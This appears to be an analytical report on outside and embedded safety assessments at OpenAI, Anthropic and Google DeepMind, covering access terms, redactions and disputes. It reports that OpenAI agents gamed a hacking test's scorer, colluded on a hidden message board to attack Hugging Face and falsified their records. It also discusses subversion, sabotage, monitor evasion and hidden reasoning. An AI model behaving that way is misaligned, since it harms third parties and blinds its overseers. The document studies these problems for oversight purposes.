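By then OpenAI had given a few outsiders much deeper access, though only to study one incident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited investigators in while its own inquiry was under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

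OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit at the end of July. In their first private report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so the company invited them back in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and in mid-August OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR credits the company for this and says it greatly strengthened the report. The quality of the investigation therefore depended on two invitations that OpenAI apparently didn't have to send.

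The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent run, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack, which seemed to grow out of attempts to cheat the automated scorer of a hacking test.

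The material was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully falsified parts of the record, though on a small scale. METR analysed only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so its figures can't show how common such behaviour is among the company's agents in general.

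OpenAI limited the scope to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. This left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Readers therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of whether it had fixed the problem. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, published the same day, Forlini (2026) pointed to matters that the company had still not disclosed.

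OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim passages in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers of a paraphrase have to trust METR's interpretation of reasoning that is sometimes hard to understand, though METR marks where it was unsure of the meaning. OpenAI also had part of one agent's name removed as intellectual property. As in its spring report on four companies, METR stated that OpenAI had cut nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text said so.

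METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, on its usual unpaid terms. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next incident. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement during drafting and negotiations over redactions, but stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, though readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

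### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's principles

The details of the attack alarmed many people in the field, and Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to its employees'. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged on X that OpenAI would do the same.

Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, wrote the document. It names four areas to assess and seven principles for conducting assessments, and it relies on two definitions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims to argue that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and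 it must also state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

The first area is the safety cases. Assessors would examine whether the evidence supports them, whether staff followed the cases' conditions, and whether training rewards deception or the evasion of restrictions. OpenAI proposed "grey box" access to its safeguards, which usually means testers know only part of how a system works. It also wanted authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls under realistic conditions.

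The first area covers much more than testing a finished model. OpenAI also wrote that access should let assessors challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. But developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, reportedly METR. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also taken part in that investigation and was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and had led a team at UK AISI, another outside evaluator.

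On 8 October, the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, TechCrunch reported that day. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them after an investigation for a "significant breach of trust", not for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises the TechCrunch report. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sent its staff a memo about the case.

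Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's safety committees and advisers. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", which encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. They argued that nobody at OpenAI would know what was allowed if behaviour that was normal in September could get someone fired in October. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

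Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have shared information in a way that colleagues considered routine, and OpenAI may have had rules against such sharing but seldom enforced them. Outsiders can't settle the matter from a denial and a statement about trust.

Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made outside assessment harder. An embedded evaluator relies on staff to mention skipped tests and unread alerts, and an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs will hesitate to mention either. Clear rules about who may speak to an assessor, and about what, could reduce that fear. The letter called for "well-defined internal procedures". OpenAI's next agreements included such procedures, but they were more restrictive than the three had wanted.

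### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which have considerably different tasks. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will see |
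|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts from that run, and its monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
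| Goodfire | Alignment and faults during training | The internal workings of models |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour because the model can learn to cheat for those rewards. Within the one run that OpenAI selected, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI has also "preliminarily agreed" to let METR test the company's monitoring again, following the three-week exercise earlier in the autumn.

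Goodfire's role is closer to that of a consultant. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is unlikely to give outsiders much reason to believe a particular claim.

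Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the restrictions. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access starting in early December and take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individuals who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it harder for OpenAI to quietly turn down reasonable requests.

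Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. The Hugging Face attack involved an internal-only model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests fail badly on an unreleased model, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public. The arrangement therefore gives the public no way to check claims about unreleased models, though the board could still act on the findings.

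OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Researchers commonly wait a few weeks so that a security flaw can be fixed, and the EU code, which OpenAI signed, allows delays of up to 30 business days in most cases for research on released models.

### How Apollo's terms would work

Apollo's agreement shows how the conditions fit together. A team of six is to work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, in two stages:

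1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three claims. Each is to describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

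Claims like these are much easier to refute than to confirm. A single clear attempt at subversion would disprove the third one. But suppose Apollo reads 10,000 transcripts, chosen at random from all of OpenAI's internal use, and finds no attempt. By a statistical rule of thumb, Apollo could then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number of transcripts checked, or 3 in 10,000. If OpenAI's agents had completed a million runs, up to about 300 of them could still have included an attempt. This limit holds only if Apollo can sample from everything and would recognise an attempt. If OpenAI chose which part of the company the transcripts came from, Apollo would learn nothing about the rest.

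OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo concluded that one training method rewarded models for hiding their mistakes, for example, OpenAI could ask it to cut the description of the method and the examples, since both would reveal how OpenAI trains models. Apollo could then explain how the cuts affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Readers would still know about the problem and that some evidence was missing, but they would have to take Apollo's word for how serious the problem was.

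Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week in October, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If the records were inconclusive, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the findings.

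There is a reasonable argument for the attestation rule, since one engineer's recollection may be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But the rule also gives OpenAI something close to a veto over facts that staff know and nobody wrote down, and those are the facts that make staff most useful to an assessor. Readers would find a refusal hard to interpret, because OpenAI might decline whether the engineer was right or wrong, or because its lawyers dislike attestations.

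Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For approved staff, the list may be a relief after the October dismissals, because it shows they have permission to talk. It is much worse for an unlisted employee who wants to report a problem, because OpenAI would learn of the approach before Apollo heard the details.

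Apollo Research called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". It has worked with OpenAI for several years. The two have jointly tested training designed to prevent scheming, and have shown that as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users ask for. This experience should make it easier for Apollo to work within OpenAI, though Apollo also has more to lose from a dispute than a new partner would.

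### Has OpenAI kept the pledge?

In September Altman pledged access like an employee's, but in its November announcement OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what each assessment needs. An assessor that has to say in advance what it needs will struggle to find problems it doesn't already suspect. In March, METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring only because its researcher could explore the company's systems.

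Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows its dealings with evaluators better than most of its critics.

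Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is the best evidence for the critics, because Transluce depends on OpenAI's cooperation and has little reason to belittle its own project.

OpenAI has defended the access it gives assessors. Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, and choosing those that matter most for the safety claims in question. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

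Some of this is fair. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in September, and the new agreement promises it four months, with checkpoints and training records. OpenAI also says assessors may receive source code where their work requires it, which is far more access than most outside testers have had. A company also has good reason to start small when it lets outsiders into its training systems. The argument about standards is weaker. No standard is generally accepted, but the AI Evaluator Forum and GovAI had both published detailed terms two months earlier, and Transluce will use one of the forum's standards to document its conditions at OpenAI.

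OpenAI also presents the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which it signed 17 days after Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, and he is probably right. The accord calls for an independent outsider to assess whether a company's controls are working, but it doesn't specify how much that outsider must see. METR's second test of the monitors would fit the accord's description best, though OpenAI has agreed to it only provisionally.

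Altman promised more than the accord requires, so meeting the accord does not show that OpenAI has kept his promise. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily, but he takes the company's citing the accord and not the promise as a sign of retreat. Altman may have been describing the programme's final form rather than its first phase, so OpenAI could still keep the promise later. Transluce expects broader and deeper access in early 2027, although it and OpenAI have not settled the details. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not provided what Altman described.

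### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo said it was not getting even the access announced in November. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

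OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had gone public while the two sides were still negotiating, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). The company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

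The word "initial" may mean that OpenAI planned to start with one training run and add the rest later, since the November agreement has two stages and Apollo's first report concerns training. But Meinke's complaint was about the full scope. If he is right, Apollo could still disprove the claim about training incentives by finding a bad incentive in the part it sees. It couldn't confirm that claim for any other model, and it would have almost no evidence to test the claim about internal use.

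Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo that Faisal quotes. The group judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and less than OpenAI had announced. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo is not independent of the earlier criticism, but its reasoning follows from the four claims.

The dispute also affects OpenAI's position on regulation. According to Faisal, the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has offered third-party assessments instead. Those assessments can be an alternative only if the assessors are able to reach a conclusion. As of 5 December, the talks were continuing and Apollo still had the right to tell the public what it could not examine.

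## Anthropic: outside reviews, then evaluators with employee-like access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR broader access than OpenAI gave its assessors a month later. Two years earlier, an Anthropic employee had doubted that any outsider could carry out a real audit.

### The 2024 dispute over audits

The employee was answering critics on an online forum who wanted Anthropic to submit to strong third-party audits. The employee knew of no third party that could perform one and called the idea "a fabricated option". Anthropic had promised to ask outside experts for feedback on its safety reports and was helping to fund new evaluators. The employee thought the company could do little more for the moment.

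The employee cited *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, in which METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. A critic replied that METR had explained why in the same post. Its earlier work had been under non-disclosure agreements, and it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. The critic argued that Anthropic could fix both problems.

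A member of METR then joined the discussion and mostly agreed with the critic. METR was short of staff and could not promise to test every developer's models at short notice. It also worried about "safety-washing", or letting people believe that it oversaw the developers when it didn't. But the METR member thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's limited capacity or expertise. Some useful work would take METR little effort, such as placing an employee inside a company to observe.

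Both sides had an interest in blaming the other, but later events mostly support METR's account. Its reviews of Anthropic became more informative as Anthropic shared more, although METR also had far more money by then.

### Testing by a competitor

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models for signs of misalignment, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results on 27 August.

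Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with apparent misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attempts to override their instructions but did worse than o3 against some jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made fewer errors but were less useful.

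A rival's advantages as a tester are its expertise, its computing power and its financial independence from the other company. Anthropic also praised o3, which suggests it wasn't simply looking for faults.

But competitors are imperfect reviewers of each other's models. Each company knew the other was about to publish findings on its models, which gave both a reason to be lenient. Both also benefit if the public thinks the industry is checking itself. Neither could show the other its training data, checkpoints or monitoring without giving away trade secrets, so the exercise stayed close to the lowest level of access. Commercial disputes can also interfere. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would keep allowing safety tests.

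### METR's first review of a sabotage report

METR could see more because it was not a competitor. In August 2025 Anthropic sent it a draft report on whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models or hiding flaws in code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it in October with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

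According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the internal review, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not reached a danger threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about tests of an early checkpoint.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions as well. These included:

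- that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability;
- that the model did no substantial reasoning beyond the text METR could read;
- that Anthropic had not trained the model to make this text look innocent;
- that Anthropic had told METR everything a researcher would consider essential.

Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because if one in five of the relevant staff would have contradicted an answer, a single interview would miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

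METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

This was also the basis of METR's main disagreement. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory reason about misaligned goals "instinctively", without writing anything down, and that Anthropic was too confident its tests would reveal this. METR considered such reasoning unlikely, partly because the model wasn't very capable, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

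Anthropic made small redactions to its own report and marked each one. METR had seen the redacted text and judged the cuts justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise one redacted passage, on how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models, and Anthropic added some detail. METR could not verify the underlying estimates of computing power. Their non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing.

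### Two reviews in the spring of 2026

For its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted text and other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places. Anthropic's report has two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each and explained how the reviews differed.

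METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had argued that Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and pointed out that people are bad at answering such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all the work.

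METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review of the expected changes, but it advised readers to start with the original. This was sensible because a developer that fixes its report after a critical review could otherwise make the review look unfair.

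METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows a gap in METR's earlier checks of redactions. Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests and other evidence that Anthropic had left out of the document. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit that evidence. A reader who sees "no redactions" might think Anthropic had published everything important.

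### Amodei's pledge

In all of these reviews, METR was responding to a document Anthropic had written. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered something broader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His two main reasons were that AI was now improving drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

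Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, effective immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the way to verify any later agreement to slow down, since a rival would otherwise have to take Anthropic's word for its pace.

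Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. When Anthropic made the pledge, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives, and several current employees had supported him. Anthropic urgently needed good news about safety, though that doesn't make the offer worthless.

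### The terms announced in October

Anthropic acted on the pledge fairly quickly, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a six-member METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied them with company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic compared the team to resident bank examiners.

Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions, which it describes as narrow. How narrow they are will depend on how Anthropic applies its reasons for secrecy. In the announcement, it said that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Redactions on commercial grounds could limit what evaluators report about whether training rewards deception, because they will need to describe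 the training.

Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic named two: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture. It was also in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

A narrower role makes sense for SecureBio, which can test a model's knowledge of pathogens without reading the company's training records. Accenture is a harder case because it earns money from installing Claude, which gives it some reason to avoid calling the model unsafe. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to large businesses. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.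 Accenture is large enough to meet the second condition, but the AI Evaluator Forum's letter is stricter and rules out other significant business with the developer.

### Who pays, and who can end it

Donors pay for METR's work, but developers also give it free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing Anthropic's share of that access would inconvenience an organisation that studies these models every day, so METR is less independent of Anthropic than it would be if donations were its only support.

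Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and can end the arrangement, since no law requires it to continue. A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and ties that were too close. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

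Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banking is misleading here because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The argument about ties is weaker, because METR's May review shows that it will publish a finding that Anthropic's case doesn't hold up. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of its completed reviews, so nobody has yet seen what either would do if METR judged a valuable model too dangerous to use.

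Ending the arrangement would at least attract attention, because Anthropic has publicly named the team and given its size. Companies could leave METR's spring review of four developers, by contrast, without the public finding out. It would be harder to notice if Anthropic kept the six evaluators but turned down more of their requests or took longer to answer them.

### Promises that Anthropic can rewrite

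Embedded evaluators can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the company can still change them. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

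Kaplan's argument has some merit. If one careful developer stops, the others may take its customers and staff. But developers make unilateral commitments because they expect to face that pressure. An outsider who had relied on the old policy would have been checking Anthropic against a promise that the company withdrew when competition made it hard to keep.

Critics used the decision against Anthropic in November. The Next Web reported that a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

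The company's fullest defence of its strategy is another essay from that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei admits to many mistakes but maintains that Anthropic's record supports its approach of leading the industry and pulling competitors towards safer practices. He thinks a halt to AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

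Outsiders can hardly check that last assurance, because it specifies no test result or incident that would change the company's mind. A METR employee inside Anthropic could report that staff were ignoring a written threshold, but could not show that the leadership had failed to act on a belief it says it doesn't hold. The critics and Anthropic are therefore partly arguing about different things. METR's access makes it easier to check what Anthropic does, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should be building these models at all.

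### What METR has published since October

Between the October announcement and 5 November, METR published three documents, each about either Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report or the speed of Anthropic's research. The Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

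Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October, under the older terms. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The other two documents came out on 5 November and drew on much more. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and time with researchers who could interpret the numbers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received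 direct access to the unreleased models.

The private version of a report can include useful details missing from the public one. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

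METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further on her own blog, writing that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

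METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Readers can examine only part of the evidence, an index that combines many test scores. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable calculations gave anything from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. The public evidence isn't enough to determine which is closer, so METR's judgement depends heavily on the evidence that readers can't examine.

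Anthropic removed most of the rest. The terms let METR disclose the removals, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. That is much better than the silence in Larkfield's second contract, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

Anthropic said that its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the cuts would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. The concern about speeding up rivals is consistent with Anthropic's wish for AI to slow down. But the same details are worth a lot of money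 to the company, so outsiders cannot tell which concern decided a particular cut.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report. He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let elected officials read what the public can't, without revealing it to competitors.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, however, so the assessment was not a clean test of the new terms. Anthropic cut nothing from the review by Jurkovic and his colleagues, who saw one document. The November team saw far more but could publish only a fraction of the evidence that had persuaded it. Evaluators with deep access will keep facing this problem, because their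 best evidence is also what the developer most wants to protect.

### Putting embedded evaluators into law

In his September essay, Amodei called on governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment. In his November essay, he outlined possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He described Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start that it hopes to formalise over time.

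Anthropic would benefit from such a law, because its competitors would have to accept the same intrusion and risk of embarrassment. That is not a reason to reject the proposal, because a company that has opened its offices while its rivals haven't is at a disadvantage, and the rivals have little incentive to follow.

A legal duty would also answer the strongest part of Gyges's objection, since Anthropic could no longer end METR's access at will. But it would not by itself limit redactions. If Congress copied the terms of the November assessment, evaluators would have guaranteed access inside every major developer, but the developers could still remove most of the evidence from the evaluators' reports. Legislators would have to decide who settles disputes over redactions and whether a regulator may read the unredacted reports.

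## Google DeepMind: the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the spring of 2024, Google DeepMind was reportedly the only leading developer that had shown Britain's AI institute its models before release. A year later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, by many accounts the best model in the world at the time, and gave it to the institute only afterwards. The public learned this five months after the release.

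### From the release to an answer

Google disclosed the role of outside testers in stages.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What it disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card | Nothing |
| 2 April | Told reporters that it had tested the model internally before release and that a card was "forthcoming" | Did not answer questions about the British and American government testers |
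| 16 April | Published a short model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | Added a 17-page document on specific safety tests | That it had used "third-party external testers", without naming them |
| 29 August | Responded to a critical letter from lawmakers | Four names, and the fact that the British institute got the model after release |

Transformer pointed out that Google's launch announcement did not mention safety. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that Google had given the British institute access to earlier generations of Gemini, so the company knew how to arrange such a test. Google had also told the public more about Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, reporting that outside groups had several weeks with the model and could turn off its safety filters.

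The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the model's release. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had replaced the promise of separate reports in the card's introduction with a statement that it might update model cards from time to time.

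Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported his two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests before it released the model, or it might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until a fuller launch. Releasing the model before finishing the tests would be much worse, because the Seoul commitments require companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it.

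Google's statements support the second explanation. It said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release, and called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". According to the document of 28 April, the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. But the document appeared 34 days after release, and outsiders had only Google's word that it had run the tests before release. The longer technical report followed in late June, three months after people started using the model.

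### The lawmakers' letter

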